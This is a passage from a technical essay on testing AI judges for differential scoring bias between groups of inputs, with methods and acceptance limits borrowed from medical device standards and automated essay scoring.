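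The method covers only scales with a few fixed options. For numerical scores, a tester could ask each rater for the lowest and highest score they would defend, then check how often the judge's score falls outside that range in each group.

### When a judge disagrees with itself

AI judges also have random error. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight models three times each on identical inputs and measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two conversations, the values were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, in the same order. Even Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

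Newer judges can be much more consistent, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was in Han and Kim's repeated comparisons. Combining runs can make an inconsistent judge more accurate. On SummaC, the majority verdict of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. Turning off random sampling, which makes a model give the same answer each time, made all three models slightly less accurate than their single-run average.

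Averaging a judge's runs, like averaging raters, reduces random error but not bias. A tester should therefore run the judge as its users will. If users will rely on one run per answer, limits of agreement based on the average of five runs would be too narrow.

### Can the judge stand in for a rater?

Since people disagree, it is unreasonable to expect a judge to match their average perfectly. The alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues sets a fairer standard, which is whether the judge represents the group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

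1. Set one rater aside. For each item, see whether the judge's score or this rater's score is closer to the scores of the remaining raters.
2. Compute the share of items on which the judge is at least as close, and the share on which the rater is at least as close.
3. Count a win for the judge if its share is significantly greater than the rater's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
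4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Nagl and colleagues applied the test to GPT-5.4-mini as a judge of legal exam solutions. The mean difference between its scores and the blind graders' scores was −0.01 points out of 100. On solutions written by people, with or without AI help, the model won against three of the five graders and passed the test. However, each grader had scored only 7 to 21 of the solutions, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of wins ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Nagl and colleagues describe the result as promising but not established.

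They also ran a version of the test that used the grade of the person who had written the exam case as the only reference. GPT-5.4-mini again won against three of five graders on human-written solutions, but against none on solutions written by language models. Its bias relative to the blind graders on the model-written solutions was only about −0.5 points, though with 15 solutions the estimate could be off by several points. The test result therefore does not show that it marked those solutions too low. The test does not measure the direction or size of an error, so it cannot replace a calculation of bias.

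A judge can pass overall and still do badly on one group of inputs. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are in a certain dialect, and the rater is closer to the other raters on all 10. The judge is closer on 55 of the remaining 90, so it wins 55 to 45, which is statistically significant with a margin of 0.15 (p is about 0.007). If the other comparisons go the same way, the judge passes despite losing on every answer in the dialect. Calderon and colleagues therefore advise testing each domain separately. Nagl and colleagues could not do so for the three areas of law, because each grader would have had only three to seven solutions per area.

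Splitting the raters by demographic group can also reveal failures that don't appear when they are pooled. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor test that does not need the same people to rate every item. The test replaces one of three human ratings per item with the judge's, and the judge passes if agreement does not fall by more than a small margin. Omar and colleagues applied it to DICES-350, a set of conversations rated for safety by people from 13 demographic groups. Four judges passed with all raters pooled, but only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group. The other three failed with Latinx raters. Agreement among the raters was only about 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend the test, so the finding needs repeating with more data.

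There is good evidence that the newer test works when the raters are accurate. On a set of images with known labels, 8 of the 9 judge setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But the test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the raters. In simulations with two groups of raters with different views, a judge that agreed with the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. A judge that is right about a minority's language could fail for the same reason.

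### When the judge is right and the raters are wrong

As models improve, more of the differences between their scores and the human reference scores will be human mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished physics problems with solutions from experts. The researchers initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. After checking with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in every such case the model's answer was correct. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The model was solving problems, not judging answers, but a judge that scored by the correct answers would have appeared wrong on the same problems.

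The remedy is to have new experts adjudicate a sample of the largest differences between the judge's scores and the human reference scores. The tester might take the 20 largest differences in each group, in either direction, and show the adjudicators both scores without saying which came from the judge. The adjudicators should give reasons for their decisions. If a group is defined by dialect or community, some of its adjudicators should belong to it.

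Correcting only these items would make the judge look more accurate than it is, because the tester would fix the human errors that counted against the judge but leave those that counted in its favor. The adjudicators should therefore also review a random sample from each group, including items on which the judge and raters agree. That sample gives a fairer estimate of the raters' error, and only it can reveal errors that the raters and the judge share. The tester should report the judge's bias measured against both the original and the adjudicated scores.

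## Choosing the groups and the items

Once the human reference is settled, the tester chooses which kinds of input to compare and which items will represent them. Oximeter testers knew from decades of studies that they should examine skin tone. An AI judge's scores can depend on almost any property of a text, so its tester needs a short list of properties likely to cause errors and a way to find affected groups that the list misses.

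### Naming groups in advance

The attributes usually considered for grouping items are dialect, language, length, format, topic, difficulty and source model (the model that wrote the answer). An attribute should be included if earlier work has found that judges react to it, or if an error on it would be especially harmful. Source model meets both criteria when the judge ranks models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models raise or lower an answer's score for resembling the style of particular language models.

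The tester shouldn't assume the direction of an error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial, simulates a judge that overrates long answers. The judge's score exceeds the human score by another 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length, and none of the tutorial's checks of reliability and agreement detects this. But *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), which compared language models with human markers of essays, found that the human scores correlated more strongly with length (0.73) than the models' scores did (median 0.42).

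Groups can also overlap. In the same essay data, the models' median weighted kappa with the human markers ranged from 0.38 to 0.58 across topics. It was highest on topics where the human scores depended least on essay length, so length may explain part of the gap between topics.

Each group needs a definition that a stranger could apply, such as "more than 300 words" instead of "long". For a continuous attribute like length, the tester can also regress the differences on the attribute, much as FDA's draft does for skin color.

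The list of groups should be short, because the judge has to pass in every one. A good judge with a 90% chance of passing each of seven independent comparisons will pass all seven only 48% of the time. Each group also needs enough items for a clear result. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reported a p-value of 0.07 for the differential bias between GPT-family and Claude-family work, so it neither established a difference nor ruled one out.

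### Finding groups nobody named

*BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that it is often hard to know in advance which groups matter. Researchers call the automated search for groups with high error "slice finding". *CASPER* (2026) describes two versions of it. A decision tree repeatedly splits the items by their properties into groups that do not overlap. A lattice search tries combinations of properties, such as long answers on legal topics, and can return overlapping groups. To search for a judge's errors, the tester would use either method to look for groups with unusual differences between judge and human scores.

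Regression is another option. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model a judge's underlying score as a multiple of the human score plus a weighted sum of text properties, such as length and sentiment. If a property's weight differs reliably from zero, that property affects the judge's score differently from the human score. Because the model estimates all the weights together, it can separate the effect of length from that of formatting if the data include enough long plain answers and short formatted ones.

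Unlike these methods, clustering doesn't need a list of measurable properties. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* examined AI judges that decide whether a document is relevant to a search query. The researchers turned each query and its document into a single embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The HDBSCAN algorithm then identified dense regions as clusters. The researchers added the human and AI labels only afterwards, so the judges' errors could not affect the clusters. The human labels did have some influence, because the researchers tried 19 instructions for the embedding model and kept one whose clusters matched those labels well. They also kept the items that fitted no cluster, since a judge might err on unusual items.

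Language models can also propose biases to test. In *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model reads a judge's wrong verdicts and explanations and names possible biases, such as a preference for novel information. It then rewrites the worse answers in a second dataset to trigger each bias. Any rise in the judge's error rate counts as confirmation, so a proposed bias with no effect would pass about half the time. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) also tests each suspected attribute, by adding and removing it, but corrects for the number of tests. It reports that Spanish fluency and formal writing, which nobody had listed beforehand, affected models' decisions in hiring, loans and admissions.

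A search through many groups will favor those that look bad partly by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 160 questions by looking things up in tables, then searched for error patterns in half the questions and checked them on the other half. Questions that needed a long chain of lookups had an error rate 67 percentage points higher than the rest in the half they searched, but only 48 points higher in the other half.

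They also shuffled the errors in a set of 115 questions so that no real pattern remained. With 41 candidate groups, their own screening method still selected at least one group 23% of the time, and checking on held-out questions reduced this to 8.5%. With the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, the rates were 4.6% before the check and 1.4% after it. Testers should therefore use both a correction and fresh data, and they need far more than 115 questions. In a simulation with 80 questions in each half, the researchers' method confirmed a true difference of 15 points only 8.7% of the time.

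A tester can search for groups in pilot data, write a rule that defines each suspicious one, and then use that rule to collect new items for the formal test. A cluster also needs a rule, such as a description that two people can apply with the same results.

### Natural samples and matched pairs

A natural sample consists of items as they occur in use, sorted into groups. The bias measured on it is the error that users will meet, but the groups usually differ in more than the attribute being tested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of negative texts that also contain more typos, so comparing them with positive texts partly measures the effect of typos. Subtracting the human reference score helps because people mark down typos too, but it does not help if the judge lowers scores for typos more than people do.

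A matched pair is two versions of one answer that differ only in the attribute being tested. Comparing their scores isolates the effect of that attribute only if the rewrite changes nothing else. Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and a tester who missed the corrections would attribute the increase to the new first letter.

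They fix this by rewriting each review twice. The second rewrite of that review began with a vowel again but still had no typos, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Comparing the original with the second rewrite shows how much the rewriting itself changed the score. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The method assumes that the side effects of rewriting are the same in both directions and that they simply add to the effect of the attribute. Dialect might violate the first assumption if a model tidies text when rewriting into standard English but not when rewriting into a dialect. Translation by fixed rules avoids this problem. Yang used texts produced partly this way, but recommends collecting future texts from native speakers.

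Evaluators should decide whether to accept a judge based on the natural sample, and can then use matched pairs to help explain a failure. If the natural sample shows a gap between dialects and the pairs do not, the cause is probably something that varies with dialect, such as topic.

### Checking the rewrites with human raters

Automatic similarity measures are not enough to show that a rewrite has left quality unchanged. Yang compared embeddings of tweets in African American English with those of human rewrites in standard English and found an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.41 for unrelated texts. But standard text with some letters swapped had a similarity of 0.956 to the original, even though swapping letters makes writing worse.

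People therefore have to rate both versions. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs for five features, including length, jargon and flattery, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. They compared the judge's preference for the altered version with the human preference, instead of assuming people would be indifferent.

The same idea works for scores. If J₀ and R₀ are the judge and reference scores for the version without the attribute, and J₁ and R₁ are the scores for the version with it, the differential bias is the mean over all pairs of:

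(J₁ − J₀) − (R₁ − R₀)

If the judge scores the altered versions 0.5 points lower on average and the raters score them 0.2 points lower, the differential bias is −0.3. The test therefore still works if the rewrite changes quality a little, as long as people rate both versions of every pair.

Raters should not know which version is the rewrite. Each rater should score both versions, with other items in between, so that the rater's strictness affects both scores equally. For a dialect, some raters should speak it, because they will notice phrases that no speaker would use.

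A tester who has human ratings for only some of the pairs has to show that the rewrites barely change quality on average. If the change in the human score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% confidence interval for the mean change is about ±0.2 points with 100 pairs and ±0.1 with 400. As in any equivalence test, the whole interval should lie within a limit set beforehand.

### When the group labels are wrong

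Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and 10% of the items in each carry the other group's label. The measured biases are then mixtures of the true ones:

- measured bias in B = 0.9 b(B) + 0.1 b(A)
- measured bias in A = 0.9 b(A) + 0.1 b(B)

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.8 × (b(B) − b(A)), so a true gap of 0.30 appears as 0.24. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) prove that, in general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β, where α and β are the shares of each labelled group that belong to the other.

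Labeling errors shrink the measured gap much more when a group is rare. If 100 of 1,000 answers are in a dialect and a classifier mislabels 10% of those and 10% of the rest, it labels 180 answers as dialect, and half of them are not. A true gap of 0.30 between the groups then appears as about 0.15.

*Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* explains that in epidemiology, random errors in classifying who was exposed to something make a real effect harder to detect but, in simple cases, do not produce more false alarms. In an equivalence test, random errors in the group labels help a biased judge pass because they make its gap look smaller. With an acceptance limit of 0.25, a judge with a true gap of 0.30 may pass because its gap appears as 0.24. Lamy and colleagues correct for this by shrinking the limit by the same factor,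 here 0.8, which lowers it to 0.20. The tester can estimate the factor by having people check a random sample of the labels in each group.

Labelling errors can also exaggerate a gap if they are related to the outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows this for approval rates when an analyst guesses people's race and the wrong guesses depend on neighborhood income. A dialect detector could have the same effect. Suppose the judge scores strongly marked dialect 0.5 points too low and mild dialect 0.1 too low, and each makes up half of the dialect group. The true gap is 0.30. If the detector recognizes only the strong half and puts the mild half in a standard group as large as the whole dialect group, the measured gap is 0.47. The judge under test should never sort the items, because its labelling errors may be related to its scoring errors.

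The best protection is to measure the attribute in two independent ways, as FDA now recommends for skin tone. Length and source model can come straight from the records, but other attributes need more care:

| Attribute | One measure | A second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect | The writer's own description | A count of the dialect's grammatical features |
| Topic | A label chosen by a person | The forum or product the prompt came from |
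| Difficulty | An expert's rating | The share of people who answer correctly |

If each measure is wrong on 10% of items and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of items, and only about 1% of those shared labels are wrong. In two equal groups, a true gap of 0.30 would then appear as 0.29. But the items they agree on may be unusually clear cases, so the tester should also report the gap under each measure.

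### Covering the whole range of quality

Many judges avoid extreme scores. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, 97% of the models' scores were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the human scores. Such a judge can appear biased between groups even if its scores depend only on quality.

Suppose a judge on a scale of 0 to 5 gives every answer a score of 1 + 0.6R, where R is the reference score. If the answers in group A have a mean reference score of 3.5, the judge's mean is 3.1 and its bias is −0.4. If those in group B have a mean reference score of 1.5, the judge's mean is 1.9 and its bias is +0.4. The differential bias is 0.8 points, even though the judge applies the same formula to both groups. A test can also miss a real gap between the groups on poor answers if one group contains only good ones.

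Under FDA's draft, at least 30% of the readings in each skin-tone group should come from each third of the range from 70 to 100% saturation. Someone testing a judge can apply the same rule to poor, middling and good answers, and use weaker models to supply enough poor ones. The tester should choose which answers to include using a separate preliminary rating. Selecting by the judge's scores or the final reference scores would favor answers whose scores were too high or too low by chance, which would create a false bias. Because a balanced sample doesn't have the mix of quality found in actual use, the tester should also report the bias after weighting the items to match that mix.

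### Refusals, unreadable verdicts and ties

A judge sometimes refuses to score an answer or returns text from which the software cannot extract a score. Dropping these items can hide a large differential bias. Suppose the judge refuses 2% of answers in group A and 15% in group B, and its bias on the rest is −0.1 in both. If the refusals are dropped, the gap between the groups appears to be zero. But if the users' software records a refusal as 0, and the refused answers have a mean reference score of 3, the bias over all answers is −0.16 in group A and −0.54 in group B.

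The tester should keep failed items in the analysis, as FDA's draft does with incomplete oximeter readings. The tester should handle failures exactly as the users' software will, including any retries, and report the failure rate for each group. If that software discards failed items, the tester can calculate the bias twice, once giving the missing items the lowest possible score and once giving them the highest. If the judge passes under only one of these assumptions, the results do not show that it is acceptable.

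Ties need the same care when a judge compares two answers. Suppose a judge prefers the first system's answer in 30 of 100 comparisons, prefers the second's in 10 and calls 60 ties. The first system's win rate is 75% if ties are excluded and 60% if each counts as half a win. Maia Polo and colleagues treat a tie as a middle category between the two preferences. Ties in human ratings should count in the same way. Three raters may give three different verdicts, leaving no majority, but scoring a preference for the first answer as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the second as 0 still gives a usable average.

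## Setting the largest acceptable difference in advance

After choosing the groups and items but before scoring them, the tester has to set the largest acceptable difference between the judge and the human raters, because someone who has seen the results can find a reason to accept almost any difference. Gerke describes a case from his own hospital, where readers measured the area of a heart chamber on CT scans. The limits of agreement ran from −2.39 to 2.36 cm², and their confidence intervals reached −2.71 and 2.69 cm². Nobody had set an acceptance limit, so the researchers had to decide afterwards whether 2.7 cm² was a small error for a chamber with an average area of 24.1 cm². Gerke suspects that setting limits in advance is harder when comparing raters than when comparing instruments, and an AI judge is more like a rater than an instrument.

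McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues (2021) give the same advice for automated essay scoring in *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring*, a guide from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which develops the GRE and TOEFL exams. If a contractor and a client both have an interest in the result, they should agree on the limits before the evaluation. But the guide treats limits as checkpoints in a wider decision, so failing one doesn't automatically rule a system out. This lets testers consider other evidence, but it also lets them make excuses for a failure. They can keep the flexibility by writing down in advance what evidence could overrule a failed limit.

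### Three grounds for a limit

Laboratory medicine has the most developed answer to where a limit should come from. A European conference in Milan in 2014 produced a consensus statement, published by Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues (2015), in *Defining analytical performance specifications*. It accepts three grounds:

- **Effect on outcomes.** Researchers study how errors of different sizes affect patients, or simulate how they change diagnoses and treatment decisions.
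- **Natural variation.** The error should be small compared with how much the measured quantity varies within and between people.
- **State of the art.** The limit is the best performance now achievable, or the performance that a certain share of laboratories reach.

In the statement, Sandberg and colleagues prefer the first two. Limits based on outcomes address what matters to patients, but they work only where the link from test to decision to outcome is strong and straightforward. Data on the state of the art are easy to get, but what laboratories can achieve may have no relation to what patients need. Sandberg and colleagues want every limit reported with its rationale, its source and the quality of its evidence. They also accept different limits for different uses of the same test. For blood glucose, they suggest simulating treatment decisions in critical care, and studying outcomes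 directly for people with type 1 diabetes who test themselves.

All three grounds have counterparts for judges. The outcome might be which answers pass a quality check or which system ranks first on a leaderboard. Natural variation is the spread of quality among the answers, and the state of the art is what the best current judges achieve. The state of the art is again the weakest ground, because every current judge may penalize the same dialect.

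A common rule in laboratory medicine bases the limit on natural variation, allowing a bias of up to a quarter of the standard deviation of results across healthy people. *Strategies to define performance specifications in laboratory medicine* mentions three levels, minimum, desirable and optimum, and this is the desirable one. The rule suits cutoffs far from the average. Normally 2.5% of healthy people have results above the upper end of the reference range, and an upward bias of a quarter of a standard deviation raises that to 4.4%. If the cutoff is at the average, the same bias moves almost 10% of people across it. Many judges' pass marks are near the middle of the scores, so a limit copied from laboratory medicine could be far too loose.

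Oosterhuis, in *Analytical performance specifications in clinical chemistry*, mentions methods based on total error among the questions the Milan conference left open. These methods add the bias to a multiple of the random spread and limit the sum, so a very repeatable instrument is allowed a larger bias than a noisy one. A judge that gives the same verdict every time would then be allowed a larger bias against a group than a less consistent judge.

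### Limits for blood pressure monitors and glucose meters

Standards for two common home devices put the limit in different forms:

| Standard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure monitors, ISO 81060-2 (2018 edition) | Mean difference within ±5 mmHg and standard deviation of the differences no more than 8 mmHg |
| Home glucose meters, ISO 15197 (2013 edition) | 95% of readings within ±15 mg/dL of the reference below 100 mg/dL and within ±15% at or above it |
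| Home glucose meters, FDA guidance (2020) | 95% of readings within ±15% and 99% within ±20% |
| Glucose meters for hospitals and clinics, FDA guidance (2020) | 95% of readings within ±12% and 98% within ±15%, or the same numbers in mg/dL below 75 mg/dL |

The blood pressure standard limits the mean and the spread of the differences separately, so precision cannot fully compensate for bias. A second criterion allows less spread as the bias grows. Testers average the differences for each participant, and the standard deviation of those averages can be at most 6.95 mmHg if the monitor has no bias, but only 4.79 mmHg if the bias is 5 mmHg. If the averages are roughly normal, both combinations put about 85% of people within 10 mmHg of the reference.

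The standard also has a clause on special patient populations, such as pregnant women, for whom a monitor that works for most adults may not work. ISO (2020) added a minimum number of participants for each cuff and a plot of the differences against arm circumference. A tester might similarly plot a judge's differences against answer length. ISO (2024) lists a new edition as in development.

Testing each population separately is better than pooling them, but it does not limit the difference in error between them. A monitor that reads 5 mmHg too high in one population and 5 mmHg too low in another meets the limit on mean error in both, even though its differential bias is 10 mmHg.

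The glucose standards count the readings that fall inside a band. This count is easy to understand and requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it doesn't show whether readings are too high or too low. It can also hide poor accuracy in a small group. If 10% of the readings come from one group and only half of those fall inside the band, the meter still reaches 95% overall when every other reading is inside.

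The shape of the band matters most at low readings. At a true glucose of 50 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, the ISO standard allows an error of 15 mg/dL and the FDA guidance for home meters allows 7.5 mg/dL. FDA also varies the limit by use, with a tighter band for hospitals and clinics.

An error grid also weights each error by the harm it could do. If a meter reads 60 mg/dL too high, a patient whose true level is 300 still needs insulin, but a patient at 50 will see a normal 110 and may not eat the sugar they urgently need. The grid plots the meter's reading against the reference and divides the chart into zones, from errors that would not change treatment to errors that could be dangerous. The ISO standard uses the consensus error grid, whose zones come from a survey of diabetes specialists, and requires 99% of readings to fall in the two safest zones.

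A tester could draw a similar grid for a judge. If answers need a 3 out of 5 to pass, scoring a 4.2 as a 4.6 doesn't affect the result, but scoring a 2.8 as a 3.2 passes a bad answer. If the answers are medical advice, passing a bad one probably does more harm than failing a good one. The tester can then set an asymmetrical acceptance limit, for example allowing a group's scores to be up to 0.20 points too low but only 0.10 too high.

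### What essay scoring has used since 2012

The closest precedent outside medicine is automated essay scoring. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out evaluation guidelines for high-stakes tests. The resulting limits are still in common use, according to McCaffrey and colleagues and Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*:

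| Measure | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa or correlation between automated and human scores | At least 0.70 |
| Fall in weighted kappa compared with two human raters | Less than 0.10 |
| Standardized mean difference, all test takers | Less than 0.10 or 0.15 |
| Standardized mean difference, each subgroup | Less than 0.10 or 0.15 |

The figure of 0.70 was chosen because, at that correlation, the automated score accounts for about half the variance in the human scores (0.7² = 0.49). The standardized mean difference is the bias divided by the standard deviation of the human scores, or by a pooled standard deviation. The subgroup limit is therefore a limit on bias, based on natural variation.

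Like the limit in the blood pressure standard, the 0.10 limit applies to each group separately, so one group at +0.10 and another at −0.10 are both at the edge of the limit even though they differ by 0.20. McCaffrey and colleagues report that ETS also standardizes the human and automated scores separately before comparing group means, which removes any offset common to everyone.

Texas uses these limits in its state reading and writing tests. In spring 2024, an automated engine scored 9.7 million written answers, and about 72% of the final scores came from the engine alone, according to Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024). The state applies a limit of 0.15 both to all students together and to each student group. The average standardized difference for each group and type of question was never more than 0.05 in either direction. But those averages cover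 many questions, and on one third-grade question the engine scored students overall 0.13 standard deviations higher than human raters did. That question passed, but would have failed a limit of 0.10.

Automated scoring of Texas's STAAR tests has remained in dispute even though it met the limits. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that about a third of the answers the Dallas school district sent for rescoring gained points, after roughly 43% the previous year. A group of Texas districts sued over the automated scoring. Districts have reason to send in answers that look underscored, so these rates do not estimate the engine's bias over all answers, but they do show how errors near a cutoff damage trust. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance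 level. This adds a check where a scoring error could change a student's level, but only for students just below a cutoff.

Other scoring systems have done worse on subgroups. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reported notable differences between e-rater and human scores for GRE essays from certain demographic groups. In *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025), a model trained on essays alone had a standardized difference of −0.25 for Hispanic and Latino students and +0.09 for white students, a gap of 0.34.

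Researchers have criticized the usual measures as well as the results. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) notes that weighted kappa depends on the distribution of scores and on the scale. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) warns that some groups are too small to check. Casabianca and colleagues found a question on which the engine predicted students' true scores poorly, even though its weighted kappa of 0.86 and standardized difference of 0.01 were easily within the limits.

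They measured prediction by the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, 1 − E/V, where E is the mean squared difference between the automated score and the true score (the average that many human raters would give), and V is the variance of the true scores. It was only 0.25 overall for the question they criticized.

A limit on overall error cannot replace a limit on differential bias, because a large bias against a small group may add little to overall error. McCaffrey and colleagues write that a value above 0.95 on this measure leaves little opportunity for bias between subgroups, but this does not hold for small groups. Suppose an engine matches the true score exactly for 90% of test takers and scores the other 10% too low by 0.7 standard deviations. E/V is then 0.1 × 0.7², or 0.049, and the measure is 0.951. If the pass mark is at the small group's mean, the engine cuts that group's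 pass rate from 50% to 24%.

### From a pass rate to a limit

A limit for a judge should come from its effect on decisions wherever someone can work that out. For a pass mark, the calculation is short. Suppose the judge's scores for a group are roughly normal, with mean m and standard deviation σ, and answers pass at a score of c or higher. Then:

pass rate = Φ((m − c) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the pass mark is at the group's mean, the pass rate is Φ(0), or 50%. If σ is 1.0 and the judge lowers all the group's scores by 0.20 points, the rate is Φ(−0.20), or 42%. A shift of 0.10 gives 46%.

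The tester can also reverse this calculation, starting from t, the largest tolerable fall in the pass rate. The limit is then σz, where z is the value for which Φ(z) = 0.5 + t. With σ = 1, a tolerable fall of 8 percentage points gives a limit of 0.20 points, 4 gives 0.10, and 2 gives 0.05. With σ = 0.8, a tolerable fall of 8 percentage points gives a limit of 0.16 points. The tester should estimate σ from pilot data so that the test results cannot influence the limit.

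Statistical methods can convert a tolerable drop in the pass rate into points on the judge's scale, but someone has to decide that a drop of 8 percentage points is tolerable. In a group of 1,000 writers, that drop means 80 who should have passed would fail. It helps to ask the people affected whether they would accept those 80 failures.

The limit applies to differential bias, which is scoring error that differs between groups. If the judge scores everyone 0.20 points too low, its user can lower the pass mark by 0.20 and make the same decisions as with correct scores. But no single pass mark is right for both groups if the judge scores only one of them too low.

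The position of the pass mark also matters. With σ at 1.0, the pass rates are:

| Pass mark | No shift | 0.10 lower | 0.20 lower | 0.30 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point below the mean | 84% | 82% | 79% | 76% |
| At the mean | 50% | 46% | 42% | 38% |
| One point above the mean | 16% | 14% | 12% | 10% |

A shift lowers the pass rate by the most percentage points when the pass mark is at the mean, but it removes a larger share of those who should pass when the mark is high. A shift of 0.20 removes about 16% of the passes when the mark is at the mean and about 27% when it is one point above. Under a rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If both groups deserve the same pass rate, that rule would allow a shift of 0.25 when the mark is at the mean but only 0.14 when it is one point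 above.

Real scores are often not normally distributed, and many judges give only whole numbers. An average shift of 0.20 might then mean that one answer in five loses a full point. If 30% of a group's answers are exactly at the pass mark, the pass rate would then fall by 6 percentage points. The safest check is to apply the error to one group's pilot scores and count the passes again.

For a leaderboard, the largest acceptable differential bias against group B is the smallest gap in true mean scores that is worth preserving, divided by the difference between the systems' shares of answers in the style of group B. Suppose the better of two systems leads by 0.10 points and writes 60% of its answers in that style, while the other writes 10%. A bias of d narrows the gap by 0.5d, so the ranking stays correct only if d is below 0.20. For a judge used in training, the effect on the final model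 is much harder to predict, and small trial runs with deliberate scoring errors may be the best available guide.

### Is "no worse than human disagreement" good enough?

Many evaluators set the limit by comparing the judge with human raters, as the essay-scoring rule on kappa and the alternative annotator test do. This is reasonable for random error. If two experts often differ by a point, a judge that randomly misses by a similar amount is no worse than one of those experts.

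Agreement between two human raters can understate the agreement a judge could reach, as Uto (2026) shows in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* The paper separates the agreement that a perfect scorer could reach from the agreement that a scorer with human-sized errors would reach. If two equally reliable raters' scores correlate at 0.64, a judge that always gave the true score would correlate with either rater at √0.64, or 0.80. A judge that reaches 0.64 has matched one noisy rater and could still improve a lot.

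The rule fails when a judge consistently penalizes one group. Suppose a human rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7 points and no bias. A judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, but it also scores group B half a point too low. Its root-mean-square error in group B is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7, so it appears as good as the human rater. If the group's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and the pass mark is at their mean, the judge's penalty cuts the pass rate from 50% to 31%. The human rater's errors fall on different people each time, so they don't consistently disadvantage one group.

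McCaffrey and colleagues usually expect human raters' errors to be unrelated to other variables, but do not assume the same of automated scores. The essay-scoring model had a standardized difference of −0.25 even though its overall agreement with the human scores was well above the human baseline. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) also found that a language model's scores for TOEFL essays had a consistent offset linked to the writer's first language, which overall accuracy could conceal. It has not established whether the offset is bias or reflects real differences in proficiency.

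The limit becomes much stricter when it is based on the difference between human raters' average scores instead of the spread of their disagreements. On the Texas questions worth two points, two human raters gave the same score only about 76% of the time, yet the average standardized difference between first and second raters was at most 0.01 in any student group. By that standard, almost any differential bias in a judge would be too large. But the two raters come from the same pool, so a penalty they share would not appear in the comparison. Human disagreement is therefore a poor basis for limiting differential bias, though it is a sensible one for limiting random error.

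### Separate limits and the burden of proof

The medical standards support setting at least two limits. The first might require the judge's root-mean-square error to be no larger than a single trained rater's. The second might limit the differential bias between any two groups to 0.20 points, for a judge whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.0. This second limit should be tightest around the pass mark, just as FDA's draft for oximeters is stricter at the saturations where doctors decide who needs oxygen. An error of 0.20 cannot change the verdict on an answer that is a full point from the pass mark, so a tester can set a wider limit there if nobody uses the scores for anything else.

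The section's limits also need a rule for how strong the evidence must be that a difference falls within them. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Ch'ng and Chua, 2026) used a significance test to compare an essay-scoring model's errors between demographic groups, and counted 15 of 19 comparisons as showing parity. Such a test has no acceptance limit, so it can miss large gaps in small samples and flag trivial ones in very large samples. Gerke describes a proposal for medical method comparisons that sets separate limits in advance for the bias and for the limits of agreement, and applies them to the ends of the confidence intervals, much as FDA's draft does for oximeters. Because more data narrows these intervals, whoever wants the judge approved has a reason to collect enough.

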